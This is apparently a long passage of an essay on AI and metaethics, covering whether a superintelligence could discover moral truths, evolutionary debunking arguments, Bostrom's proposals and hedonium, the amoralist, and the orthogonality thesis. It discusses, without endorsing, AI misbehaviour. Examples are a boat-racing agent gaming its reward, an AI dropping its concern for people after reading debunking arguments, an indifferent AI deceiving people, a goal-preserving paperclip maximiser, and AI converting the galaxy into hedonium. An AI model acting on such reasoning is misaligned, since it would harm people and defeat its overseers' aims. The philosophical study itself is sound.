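We don't know how much people's values would converge if they reflected for longer. As human knowledge has grown, people have extended moral concern to more and more others, including animals, which hints at some convergence. Muehlhauser says his own values have moved in this direction as he has learned more and talked to people who disagree with him, but he regards both facts as weak evidence. For example, people also became richer and safer while knowledge grew, so it is hard to tell which change widened their concern.

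### Enhanced people or a separate mind

Intelligence amplification would start with human moral cognition, whereas a separate AI might have little of it. How much this difference matters depends partly on what morality is. If "right" refers to what we would conclude after reflection, changing our way of thinking could lead us away from the answer. If there are moral truths that don't depend on us, human ways of thinking could make them harder to find.

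Biological enhancement would probably change the least. A woman with a better memory would still have a body, a childhood, and friends who get angry when she lies to them. If Prinz is right that emotions are part of moral judgement, she would keep that part too. But brain systems have more than one function, and a treatment that improved her concentration might also weaken her sense of guilt. She might not notice, since she would judge the result with the brain that the treatment had changed. On Arbital's theory, as with the pill, cruelty would still be wrong, but she would be less able to tell that it was.

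An accurate enough brain emulation would keep a person's memories and character, but it would lose her ordinary life. Delacroix thinks moral habits are anchored in the body, so an emulation that never eats, tires or grows old might gradually lose some of them. Its speed could also isolate it. If it ran at a thousand times human speed and a friend took ninety minutes to think about a question, it would wait more than two months of its own time for the answer.

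Working closely with AI would leave the brain as it is. A person could ask an AI to find the facts, list the arguments and point out her inconsistencies, and then judge for herself. But if the AI chose which arguments she saw, she might end up with its opinions while believing she had reached them by her own reasoning.

A separate AI would be easier to test. Its developers could ask it the same moral questions in a thousand orders and wordings, or undo a change that made its answers worse. They couldn't make a philosopher forget a case she had already read, such as the footbridge. But human writing might be the AI's only link to human moral life. And as the study of reward models showed, two AIs trained on the same human judgements can still acquire different biases.

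Wei Dai would prefer to stop the development of more powerful AI for a long time and use that time to make people better thinkers. He thinks the difficulty of philosophy is a reason to pause, in addition to the usual worries about controlling AI. Every philosophical argument has counterarguments, which have replies of their own, and the number of lines of argument quickly becomes enormous. Philosophers who have read the same arguments still disagree about what those arguments support. AI could extend the arguments much further, but then there might be too much for any human to read. People would be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusions, even if no one had shown that it was good at this.

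Dai finds it alarming that AI companies employ so few philosophers. He compares this to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. He recognises that the comparison overstates what philosophers can offer, because moral philosophers, unlike physicists, have no settled theories to teach the engineers.

Human enhancement is at an early stage. In a discussion of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one commenter said his company was making significant but slow progress on changing many of a person's genes at once, which would be needed to enhance either adults or embryos. He also thought that if anyone solves the problem of making AI safe, it will most likely be clever people already working on it.

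A pause might have to be very long for enhancement to make a difference. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. That would be an extraordinary political achievement. But if scientists learned how to enhance embryos safely by 2030, the first enhanced children would be only about ten years old when the superintelligence arrived. The pause would have to last decades longer unless adults could benefit from enhancement too.

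In an online discussion between Dai and the philosopher William MacAskill, another participant asked each of them what people should do if no pause comes. The participant offered MacAskill three possible positions:

- A sane world would pause, but ours won't, so the best remaining option is to make AI better at philosophy as quickly as possible.
- AI that does what people intend won't corrupt their values. Each person could receive a share of the universe's resources, use it as they like, and trade with people who have different moral views.
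- People should hand the hardest moral questions over to AI completely. If it can match the best human philosophers on familiar questions, it is no more likely than they are to go wrong on new ones.

The last position has some appeal because, as the participant pointed out, political leaders would probably make the decisions in a hurry rather than after a long and careful debate, and an AI might reason better than they do. But an AI's good performance on familiar questions is limited evidence that it would do well on new ones. A human philosopher shares a kind of mind with the people who must live with her answer, so they may recognise her mistakes on an unfamiliar question more easily than an AI's.

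The participant asked Dai how he would spend a billion dollars on AI labour if there were no pause. Dai said it would depend on what the AI was like. He had recently come to think that people are very bad at strategy as well as philosophy, so good strategic advice might be even more valuable than philosophical skill. He would ask the AI which questions to ask it and what else to do with the money.

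Dai saw two difficulties with this plan. People in power might not think to ask such questions, or might not trust the answers. And different people could get very different answers from AI. He wondered what Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, would tell Musk about philosophy.

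## Whether a superintelligence could find out which moral claims are true

Suppose two people asked different AIs whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has since died, and the AIs gave opposite answers. One of the AIs must be wrong, but only if the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. Philosophers disagree about whether it has one, and what a superintelligence could find out about the question depends on which position in metaethics is right.

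### What there would be to discover

Suppose Nina promised her dying father that she would never sell his house. He died ten years ago, nobody else knows about the promise, and she would like the money. Would it be wrong to sell?

A naturalist would tell Nina to find out which natural property wrongness is, and then check whether selling the house has it. A superintelligence would be far better than people at the second step. If wrongness is the property of causing suffering, it could predict how guilty Nina would feel and what the money would do for her children. If wrongness is the property of weakening habits that let people trust one another, it could predict whether she would take her next promise less seriously. But these predictions wouldn't show which of the two properties wrongness is.

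Finding out which moral claims are true is harder than finding out what water is. Chemists could identify water as H2O because H2O explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. A superintelligence could look for a property that explains equally well why people condemn what they condemn, but someone could accept that explanation and still ask whether people condemn the right things.

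*Dialogue*, an online exchange, discusses whether goodness is a *natural abstraction*, roughly a concept that many different minds would arrive at by studying the world. One thesis there is that neither people nor language models have discovered such a concept yet. Our morals work in situations close to everyday experience and fail badly outside them. A real discovery should tell us, for example, which of two constitutions is better or what someone with power over everyone else ought to do.

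According to non-naturalists, no measurement would show whether Nina may sell. Nina would have to think about similar cases, such as a promise to someone in a coma, and look for a principle that explains them all. A superintelligence could consider millions of cases and notice every inconsistency. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares moral truths of this kind to mathematical ones. A correct proof is correct whether a person, an AI or an extraterrestrial finds it. She thinks that if moral truths are real in the same sense, there is "a decent chance" that people and AIs will agree about them.

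But a proof shows only what follows from its axioms. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees, but in other, equally consistent geometries they don't. Physicists could take measurements to investigate which geometry fits the space around us. If one set of moral axioms implied that Nina may sell and another implied that she may not, a superintelligence would have nothing to measure. It would have to see directly that one set was true. Many non-naturalists think people can sometimes do this, but nobody knows whether the ability grows with intelligence, because nobody knows how it works.

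A constructivist might ask which rules about deathbed promises people would accept under fair conditions. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI would find moral truths more easily if they depended on our attitudes, because we can verify claims about what people would care about in other circumstances. But he points out that we can't verify whether moral truths do depend on our attitudes. So a superintelligence could be almost certain what Nina would conclude after a century of reflection, but unsure whether her conclusion would determine what is right.

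If relativism is true, the machines that answered Musk and the Pope could both be correct, each by the standards of the person who asked. Nina might learn that selling is wrong by the standards of her father's village and acceptable by those of the city where she lives, but still not know which standards to follow.

On a noncognitivist view, a superintelligence could show Nina that her attitudes conflict, for example by pointing out that she has never forgiven her brother for breaking a similar promise, but it couldn't discover which attitude she should give up.

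If error theory is true, a superintelligence might search for moral truths and find none. But a mind that couldn't detect moral truths would also find none, so the result would be good evidence that there are none only if the search would probably have found any that existed.

| View | What there is to discover | How to look for it | Where more intelligence would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalism | Which natural property wrongness is, and which acts have it | Science, plus an argument that identifies the property | Greatly with checking acts, less clearly with identifying the property |
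| Non-naturalism | Moral truths that science can't measure | Reflection on cases and principles | With consistency, and perhaps with seeing which axioms are true |
| Constructivism | What a procedure of thought or agreement would yield | Predicting the outcome, or running the procedure | Greatly, once someone has chosen the procedure |
| Relativism | What each culture's or person's standards imply | Anthropology and logic | Greatly, but not with choosing between standards |
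| Noncognitivism | Conflicts among attitudes, and facts that might change them | Psychology and logic | With consistency, but not with choosing between consistent sets of attitudes |
| Error theory | That there are no moral truths | Philosophical argument | Perhaps with proving it |

### Why facts are not enough

A test from logic shows why adding more facts doesn't close Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Suppose somebody claims that a long list of facts about Nina, her father and the house logically implies that selling the house is wrong. If the list contains no moral words, such as "wrong", the argument should work equally well with a different word in the conclusion. The same facts would then imply that selling the house is lucky, and also that it is unlucky. They can't imply both, so they don't imply that it is wrong either. The result would be the same even if the list included every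 fact in physics and psychology.

One trick exception is that "Nina made a promise" implies "Nina made a promise or selling the house is wrong". But it also implies "Nina made a promise or selling the house is lucky", so we learn nothing from it about whether selling is wrong.

Facts don't make a moral claim more probable by themselves. A superintelligence might start with even odds that animals' pain matters, then learn a new fact about pigs' nerves. To update its odds, it would compare how likely that fact is if animals' pain matters with how likely it is if their pain doesn't matter. Pigs would have the same nerves in both cases, so the two likelihoods are equal and the odds stay even, however many such facts it learns.

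This is true even if the physical facts completely determine the moral ones. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, a reader called lump1 observes that two physically identical universes could hardly differ in what is right and wrong, but adds that this doesn't help us find out what the moral facts are. For example, we can know that animals' pain matters either in both our universe and an exact copy of it or in neither, without knowing which.

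The odds change only if the superintelligence assumes some connection between moral claims and things it can observe. The earlier calculation about killing a dog or a pig relied on the assumption that people are twice as likely to have a moral intuition if it is true as if it is false. Any such assumption is a *bridging assumption*, because it links claims about what is to claims about what ought to be.

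### Trusting the best reasoner

One possible bridging assumption uses the standards by which people already judge moral reasoning. They tend to admire a reasoner who is careful, considers everyone affected, learns from experience and isn't swayed by the wording of a question. Let f(r) be the score that a reasoner r would get by these standards, and let r* be the reasoner with the highest score of all. The assumption is then:

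If r* concludes that an act is wrong, it is wrong.

This has a practical advantage. Arbital points out that nobody can tell an AI to compute what is "right", because the AI needs a computable question, not a word. "What would r* conclude?" is such a question, at least in principle, because people's standards are a matter of psychology.

The assumption can't be proved, but neither can some others that everyone accepts. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because we assume that the future will be like the past, and we can't prove that without assuming it. Trusting the best reasoner may be just as sensible as assuming that the future will be like the past.

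It seems less safe to me than to expect a sunrise, if only because the standards themselves have changed.

Athenians in Aristotle's time might have given their highest score to a reasoner who defended slavery. If the reasoner people score highest were always right about morality, slavery would have been right then. The Athenians could have claimed that only their own standards count, just as we could about ours.

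Searching for the reasoner with the highest possible score also creates a problem, because that reasoner could be the one that is best at seeming wise. A teacher who marks ten essays will probably give the best mark to a good one. If she could choose from every possible essay, the top mark might go to one that exploits her weaknesses, such as a liking for confident prose.

Another possibility, which Bentham's Bulldog considers, is that an ideal utilitarian and an ideal follower of Immanuel Kant, who thought some acts were wrong whatever their results, would reason equally well. If one concluded that Nina may sell the house and the other that she may not, the assumption would make selling both right and wrong.

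We can avoid these contradictions by assuming only that the conclusions of good reasoners are evidence of moral truth, not that they guarantee it. But they are evidence only if our standards for good moral reasoning are somehow connected to moral truth, and some philosophers think evolution gives us reason to doubt that they are.

### The evolutionary debunking argument

Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024) introduces the problem with a story adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. Your belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it, because the pill would have made you believe it whether or not it was true.

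A debunking argument treats natural selection like the pill. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Sharon Street, who published it in 2006. With its steps spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection did a great deal to shape people's moral attitudes.
2. Selection favours attitudes that help people leave descendants, whether or not those attitudes are correct.
3. We have no reason to think that knowing independent moral truths would have helped people leave descendants.
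4. So it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our moral attitudes matched such truths.
5. So if moral truths are independent of us, our moral beliefs are unjustified.

The claim that selection shaped our attitudes is most convincing for widespread ones, such as the belief that parents should look after their children. It is less convincing for beliefs that spread recently through argument, such as the belief that women should vote, although those arguments may have relied on older attitudes about fairness.

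The claim that selection ignores moral truth depends on a contrast with perception. Selection favoured accurate sight because an ancestor who couldn't see a cliff might walk off it. An ancestor who cared for her children left more descendants than one who neglected them, and would have done so even if parents had no duties to their children.

Joyce argues that people have an inborn capacity for moral judgement because it helped their ancestors cooperate. If so, we can explain why people have moral beliefs without supposing that any are true. He concludes that our moral beliefs lose their justification.

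Street gives up the idea that moral truths are independent of us, and adopts a form of constructivism, rather than conclude that nobody can know right from wrong. Nobody worries that evolution has misled us about etiquette, because our attitudes settle what is polite. If they also settle what is right, creatures with a different evolutionary history would have different moral truths, and could know them.

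Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism gives complete protection. Constructivists claim that their own view of morality is true whatever anyone thinks of it, and evolution might have biased our judgement about that too. Individual moral beliefs could also be mistaken. Suppose a man thinks it is always wrong to waste food, but would give up this belief if he had full information, including about how it evolved. On a simple form of constructivism, his belief is false. A superintelligence could be very good at finding mistakes like his.

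Some debunking arguments target only particular beliefs. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's welfare. François Jaquet argues that it undermines the belief that humans matter more than other animals. A superintelligence could use such arguments to discard beliefs with suspicious origins and reason from the rest, provided some survived.

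### What debunking means for AI values

If our moral beliefs are hopelessly mistaken, it makes little sense to give them to a machine. We might instead tell it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is. Dale and Saad reply that choosing this instruction also requires a moral judgement, so an argument that debunks all moral judgements debunks this one too. But they think that arguments against all our values at once are probably the least plausible kind. Rejecting an argument may be more reasonable than giving up all the beliefs it would overturn.

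Even a bad debunking argument could affect an AI's values. Suppose developers train an AI to care about people without showing it such arguments, and it reads about them after its release. It might decide that its concern for people is unjustified and stop caring. Removing every mention of the arguments from its training data would be very difficult, and a capable AI might think of them itself. If it noticed that someone had hidden them, it might take that as a sign that they were good.

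Training an AI to respond correctly to debunking arguments would be difficult because experts disagree about which ones succeed, so developers have no agreed set of correct answers to train it on. The AI might also apply the arguments too broadly. If it learned to accept Jaquet's argument that prejudice against animals comes from tribal instincts, it might go on to reject loyalty to friends and family, which may come from the same instincts. It might also apply debunking arguments to its own original values, since it would know that humans had chosen them.

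Dale and Saad would rather an AI change its values too little than too much in response to such arguments, because a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous. They propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. In one proposed test, three copies of GPT-4 would represent utilitarianism, a morality of duties, and common sense. Researchers would show them invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of evolution, then ask them to vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. Under a unanimity rule, one vote against would prevent the killing.

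This might prevent a disaster, but it isn't a way to discover moral truth. If the representative of common sense voted against the killing and the other two voted for it, the vote wouldn't show who was right.

### Learning from people or starting from nothing

Current AI systems learn about morality largely from human writing and human feedback. If natural selection gave people unreliable moral intuitions, a machine that copies those intuitions will be unreliable too. Training on human feedback doesn't by itself fix this, because people may rate a false moral answer as highly as a true one.

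A machine that learned nothing from human moral judgements would avoid this problem, but lump1 worries that it might have no starting point for moral reasoning. Philosophers often reject a moral theory because it has a repugnant implication, such as that it would be right to torture one child to amuse a large enough crowd. A machine without our evolutionary history might not find this repugnant. It could work out what every consistent moral theory implies, including one on which the worst possible crime is stepping on the cracks in a pavement, and still have no reason to prefer any of them.

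Sekatskaya suggests that AIs might arrive at some moral norms independently. Sharks and dolphins evolved separately but have similar bodies because both had to adapt to swimming. Similarly, any intelligent beings that need to cooperate might come to accept a rule against killing members of their own group. A naturalist who identifies morality with whatever makes cooperation work could count this as a discovery of moral truth. A debunker would say that the rule spread because it was useful, not because it was true. The rule would protect humans only if the AIs counted them as part of the group.

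### Realist replies

Some philosophers object that debunking arguments would undermine too many other beliefs. Being right about the nature of time or very large infinities didn't help our ancestors survive and reproduce. If that is enough to discredit moral beliefs, it may also discredit much of philosophy and mathematics, including the philosophical principles debunkers rely on. A debunker could answer that mathematics has independent support because science depends on it, but that answer is less useful for defending the debunker's own principles about when a belief is justified.

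Other realists, such as David Enoch, offer a third-factor explanation. Natural selection gave people attitudes that promote survival. If survival is usually good, those attitudes tend to favour good things. The match between our attitudes and the moral truth is then no coincidence, even though the moral truth didn't cause the attitudes.

The explanation assumes that survival is usually good, a moral claim that natural selection would have led us to believe whether or not it was true. Critics therefore consider the explanation circular, as if the person who took the pill defended his belief by pointing out that baobabs grow in Australia. Realists can reply that every basic source of knowledge has this problem. For example, we can't check whether our senses are reliable without using them.

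The comparison with the pill is also imperfect. Someone who distrusts his belief about baobabs can ask a botanist or go to Australia. But we can't investigate morality without relying on some moral beliefs, so if we have to set them all aside, no discovery could restore our confidence in them. Realists conclude that the debunkers demand too much, while debunkers conclude that we know very little about morality. A superintelligence couldn't settle this dispute with more information about evolution, because both sides could already agree about evolution.

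Some realists also reply that natural selection gave people a general ability to reason, which they can use for purposes that never affected survival. Bentham's Bulldog cites Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. Solving it didn't help anyone have more children, but people can make progress on it. If moral knowledge comes from the same ability, a superintelligence might have much more moral knowledge than people do.

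### The case for AI philosophers

Bentham's Bulldog uses this comparison with evolution to argue that AI could discover moral truths. He gives "maybe 60% odds" that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but he doesn't predict when this might happen. He thinks AIs that failed to find these answers would probably still get closer to them than people do.

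Like Wei Dai, he thinks AI could make quick progress in philosophy because philosophers need few experiments. He acknowledges that this doesn't show AI would be good at philosophy. An AI with bad methods could also reach bad conclusions quickly.

His more important argument is that people already know many things they can't directly verify. We know that stars continue to exist after they move beyond the part of the universe we can see, and that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago, complete with false memories and fossils. He thinks people have philosophical knowledge of this kind too, for example that average utilitarianism is false. That theory says the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. A common objection is that it implies that if everyone alive were in terrible agony, creating more people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement. Developers could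 plausibly reproduce in a machine whatever enables people to know such things, and they would be aiming at good reasoning more directly than evolution did.

The examples about stars and the age of the universe show that we can know things we can't verify. They don't show that we can know moral truths, because an error theorist can agree about the stars and deny that any theory of welfare is correct. The example about average utilitarianism is more relevant, but it assumes there is a moral truth to know. The argument is therefore most persuasive to someone who already thinks people have some moral knowledge. For that person, it would be strange if no machine could ever have more.

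Bentham's Bulldog also expects advanced AIs to do a huge amount of work on making AI better at philosophy, and they may find methods nobody has thought of yet. He concedes that there may be no such method, or that finding one may require the ability it is meant to provide.

### Consistent but mistaken

He also worries that reasoning might only make a mind's beliefs more consistent. A mind that started with the wrong beliefs might end up with beliefs that are consistent but still wrong.

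*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) compares two theories about the value of populations. According to *totalism*, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. According to *critical-level theories*, adding a happy person makes the world better only if that person's welfare is above some level, c. In both theories, a person with welfare w contributes w − c to the value of the population, and totalism is the version in which c = 0.

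Suppose one world has a billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and another has a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each:

| | A billion people at 100 | A trillion people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism (c = 0) | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Critical level of 10 (c = 10) | 90 billion | −9 trillion |

Totalism gives the larger population ten times the value of the smaller one. Critical-level theory with c = 10 ranks the larger population as worse than having no people at all. Both theories are consistent, and a superintelligence could apply either to any population without making a mistake. But the calculations don't show what c should be. To find out, the superintelligence would have to rely on some moral judgement, such as that the larger population is worse, and we would need a reason to trust that judgement.

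Bentham's Bulldog thinks a superintelligence might start with better intuitions. People are bad at picturing large numbers, so they may prefer a world with fewer people because they can't imagine what a trillion lives would add. A mind without this limitation might compare the two worlds more accurately. He also suggests that the habits of thought that make a mind accurate in testable subjects might make it accurate in ethics. But he allows that ethics could require different starting intuitions, and he doesn't think a general superintelligence would obviously be exceptionally good at philosophy.

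### Telling an AI to do what is right

If a superintelligence could discover moral truths, its designers could adopt Bostrom's moral rightness proposal and tell it to act on them. They would then avoid some of the difficult choices that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires, such as whose wishes to extrapolate and how far.

In a passage that Delacroix quotes, Bostrom suggests that if the AI thinks it sufficiently probable that there are no suitable "non-relative truths about moral rightness", it could follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition instead or shut itself down. Bentham's Bulldog proposes instead that the AI act like a parliament of moral theories. If half of humanity would accept totalism after ideal reflection, totalists would get half the seats.

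These fallbacks deal with error theory and relativism, but a debunking argument could lead the AI to conclude that there are moral truths and that no one, including itself, can know them. It would then have no reason to use a fallback meant for a world without moral truths, and no way to carry out its main instruction. Designers would need to tell it what to do in that case too.

Delacroix objects to the assumption behind the fallback, that ethics can be objective only if moral realism is true. She thinks ethics is never finished, because people change as they learn to live together, and their answers to moral questions change with them. If the AI found no independent moral truths and shut itself down, people would still be trying to find better ways to live. And if it announced a final answer, they might lose the habit of thinking about how to live themselves.

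### If the true morality is bad for people

Bostrom recognised that a superintelligence might discover a morality that is terrible for humans. In an example that Häggström discusses, the true morality is a form of utilitarianism that permits an act only if no other possible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn everything it could reach into *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die.

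Bostrom's moral permissibility proposal is meant to be less demanding. The AI would consider only morally permissible acts and choose the one that CEV favours. For example, if morality allows people to spend money on a holiday when they could have given it to charity, it might also allow the AI to help them take the holiday. But on the kind of utilitarianism in the hedonium example, only the best act is permissible, so the AI would still have to turn everyone into hedonium.

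Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI could leave the Milky Way for humans and other animals and use the rest of the accessible universe for hedonium. This would give up only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure, because about a hundred billion other galaxies would be available. He said he would be inclined to prefer this, and thought doing so was consistent with giving morality great weight.

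Häggström disagrees. He thinks the pleasure in other galaxies is irrelevant because the choice affects only the Milky Way. He imagines that the galaxy could support 10²⁴ flourishing beings if it remained a preserve, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones if it didn't. Choosing the preserve would then deprive the universe of a vast number of happy lives. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doesn't see how it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

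A superintelligence would have to decide whether our horror at the hedonium example is evidence about morality or a bias to correct. Someone might treat it as evidence that this kind of utilitarianism is false, because any theory that requires killing everyone must be mistaken. According to lump1, philosophers usually test moral theories this way. A debunker would reply that natural selection would have made us hate the idea of our own extinction whether or not it was wrong.

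Bentham's Bulldog thinks people could avoid much of the conflict by making a deal in which humans keep the solar system and AIs use distant parts of space for whatever is morally best. He also argues that we have reason to care about moral truths even if we don't care about them yet. If a glass of water is poisoned and you don't know it, you still have a reason not to drink it, because you wouldn't want to if you knew. In the same way, if enough reflection would make you want to do what is right, you have a reason to do it now.

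This works well if moral truths describe what we would want after reflection. But then the moral rightness proposal and CEV might lead to much the same result, and neither would kill everyone unless people would want that on reflection. If moral truths are completely independent of us, people could understand that hedonium is best and still not want to die for it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that on standard views we should then do what is objectively valuable anyway, and that few people believe in objective moral truths without caring about them. But someone who cares about moral truth may also care about her children's lives, and she would still have to decide whether to let the superintelligence go ahead.

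## Whether a mind could understand morality without feeling or caring

A superintelligence might discover that cruelty is wrong and be unmoved by this fact. Some philosophers would say it knows that cruelty is wrong but doesn't care. Others would say its indifference shows that it hasn't fully understood what "wrong" means.

Philosophers disagreed about whether a person could understand morality without caring about it long before anyone raised the question about machines. Suppose Victor is a professor of ethics. He can distinguish being cruel to a dog from merely hurting it, as a vet does when she sets a broken leg, and he explains the difference better than any of his colleagues. He says it would be wrong to kick his neighbour's dog for fun. But if he felt like kicking it, the thought that it was wrong wouldn't make him hesitate, and he would only check that nobody was watching.

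### The amoralist

Philosophers call someone like Victor an *amoralist*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but is utterly indifferent to them. Externalists say Victor does make these judgements but lacks the motivation. Internalists, who think moral judgements always motivate, have to say either that he is a little reluctant after all or that he isn't really making a moral judgement.

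The English philosopher R. M. Hare thought that amoralists use moral words as if in inverted commas. When Victor says that kicking the dog is "wrong", he means only that other people call that kind of thing wrong. An atheist might similarly tell a visitor that eating pork is "sinful" in this town. Hare thought that judging an act wrong is partly telling oneself not to do it, so someone who feels no pull to refrain hasn't judged it wrong.

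This explanation works less well if Victor disagrees with everyone around him. Suppose he lived among the Parisians who burned cats, and he said that burning them was wrong although everyone else approved. He couldn't be reporting what they called wrong. Hare could answer that Victor was reporting what they would call wrong if they thought harder. But if Victor also invented the arguments that would convince them, as a superintelligence might, it would be odd to say he was only repeating other people's opinions.

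Michael Smith, another internalist, compares the amoralist to a woman who has been blind from birth but has a device that lets her feel the colours of objects on her skin. She calls ripe tomatoes red and never makes a mistake. People disagree about whether she fully grasps what "red" means, so using a word correctly may not be enough for understanding it. Smith thinks that Victor, too, could use "wrong" correctly without fully grasping what it means.

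Smith's main argument for internalism is that people's motives usually change with their moral judgements. If you convince a good woman that she ought to vote for a different party, she will normally start wanting to vote for it. Externalists can explain this by saying that she has a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith finds this an unattractive picture of a good person, since a good father helps his daughter because she is in trouble, not just because helping her is right. But a person could have both kinds of desire, and the general one would be useful whenever they changed their mind about what was right.

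Smith allows for exceptions. A woman with severe depression may judge that she ought to visit her mother and feel no wish to go. Many internalists therefore defend a weaker view, which Dung calls conditional internalism. On this view, a moral judgement motivates anyone who meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet the condition, and could then sincerely judge that cruelty is wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

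Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "understand". We could ask Victor for moral advice without settling that dispute, because his indifference doesn't make his answers less correct. But it does give us a reason to check his answers, since he wouldn't mind deceiving us if it suited him.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligent Victor is possible. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, where intelligence is the ability to find effective ways of achieving goals and a final goal is one that a mind pursues for its own sake. The thesis is about which minds could exist, so it could be true even if most intelligent machines had good goals, for example because their designers worked hard to produce them.

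In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the thesis but admits that it is false if taken literally. An AI that wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and one that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. For other goals, he argues that designers can reward a machine for any success they can measure, and that the methods that make a machine good at earning rewards work whatever the rewards are for. Someone who rejects the thesis has to say that there is some goal no highly capable machine could have, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build a machine with that goal.

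Armstrong's most powerful examples are theoretical machines that would need impossible amounts of computing power. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines people could build, not to have proved it. Dung adds some evidence from existing systems. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns to maximize rewards that its developers define. Systems trained this way can become very good at pursuing pointless goals. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of finishing the race.

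An AI that steers a boat in circles is far less capable than a superintelligence, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems whatever its reward. He also says that his reasoning may not apply to systems trained in other ways, and he describes most of his case as a defence of the thesis against objections, not a direct argument for it.

One objection, made in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that evolved intelligence includes values from the start, because what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution would produce a mind that cared only about paperclips. But a rat that learns where to find food has values without having moral ones, so a mind whose intelligence and values developed together could still be indifferent to cruelty.

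### Whether moral reasoning would change its goals

Dung examines two arguments that a superintelligence would have to be moral. The first builds on the familiar argument that a mind that reasoned better than us would also reason better about ethics, and concludes that such a mind would see that making paperclips isn't worth killing anyone for. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suggests that learning to respond to morally important features of a situation may be closely connected with learning to respond to evidence. If so, designers might be unable to remove a highly intelligent machine's moral ability without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

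Dung replies that this argument doesn't address the orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence is independent of final goals, not of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider its goal but would have no motive to, because changing the goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

This reply works better against someone who thinks moral knowledge is enough than against Railton. If responding to a child's pain includes being moved to help, and machines can't become intelligent without learning to respond this way, then intelligence would bring some moral motivation. Railton offers this as a hypothesis and supports it partly with evidence about psychopaths, which may not apply to machines because psychopaths have human brains.

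Dung also considers the objection that people often reflect on their final goals and change them. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. A hunger striker seems to be a counterexample, but she still feels hungry, so she may have overruled the drive without changing it. Dung also answers that people and machines may differ, because developers can set a machine's goals by a process unrelated to its reasoning.

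#### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear AI rely on two different ideas of intelligence. They set out the usual argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction.

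They say the first premise is about *general intelligence*, a greater degree of the kind people have, while the second is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid even if both premises are true.

General intelligence includes being able to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because she sees that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. Müller and Cannon imagine an advanced machine for playing the board game Go. People who fear AI expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but not to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a machine that can think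 so widely about means would never think about its ends.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is all the argument needs. He goes through four things that might keep a superintelligence from acting on better goals:

- It might be unable to reflect on its goals. He rejects this, because people can do it and a superintelligence can by definition do whatever thinking people can.
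- It might be able to reflect but not do so. He thinks it would sometimes reflect, but doesn't know how often.
- It might reflect but keep its goals. He expects this in nearly all cases.
- It might change its goals but not act on the new ones. He rejects this too, because a machine's goals are whatever it acts to achieve.

For example, a paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would need some standard for deciding which goal is better. Since its goal is still to maximise paperclips, it would choose whichever option leads to more of them, which would usually mean keeping that goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy paperclips unless it adopts the new goal, and promises it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The machine then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

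Häggström also thinks a Go machine could consider whether it is better to keep promises and conclude that it isn't. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the Go machine uses "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal, is also false, so greater intelligence would make the machine less likely to believe it.

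But a machine that used "better" only in this way would not yet be thinking about the question people ask. It could learn what they mean, as Häggström accepts. But he expects that if it worked out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, it would ask why it should care, which would make it another Victor.

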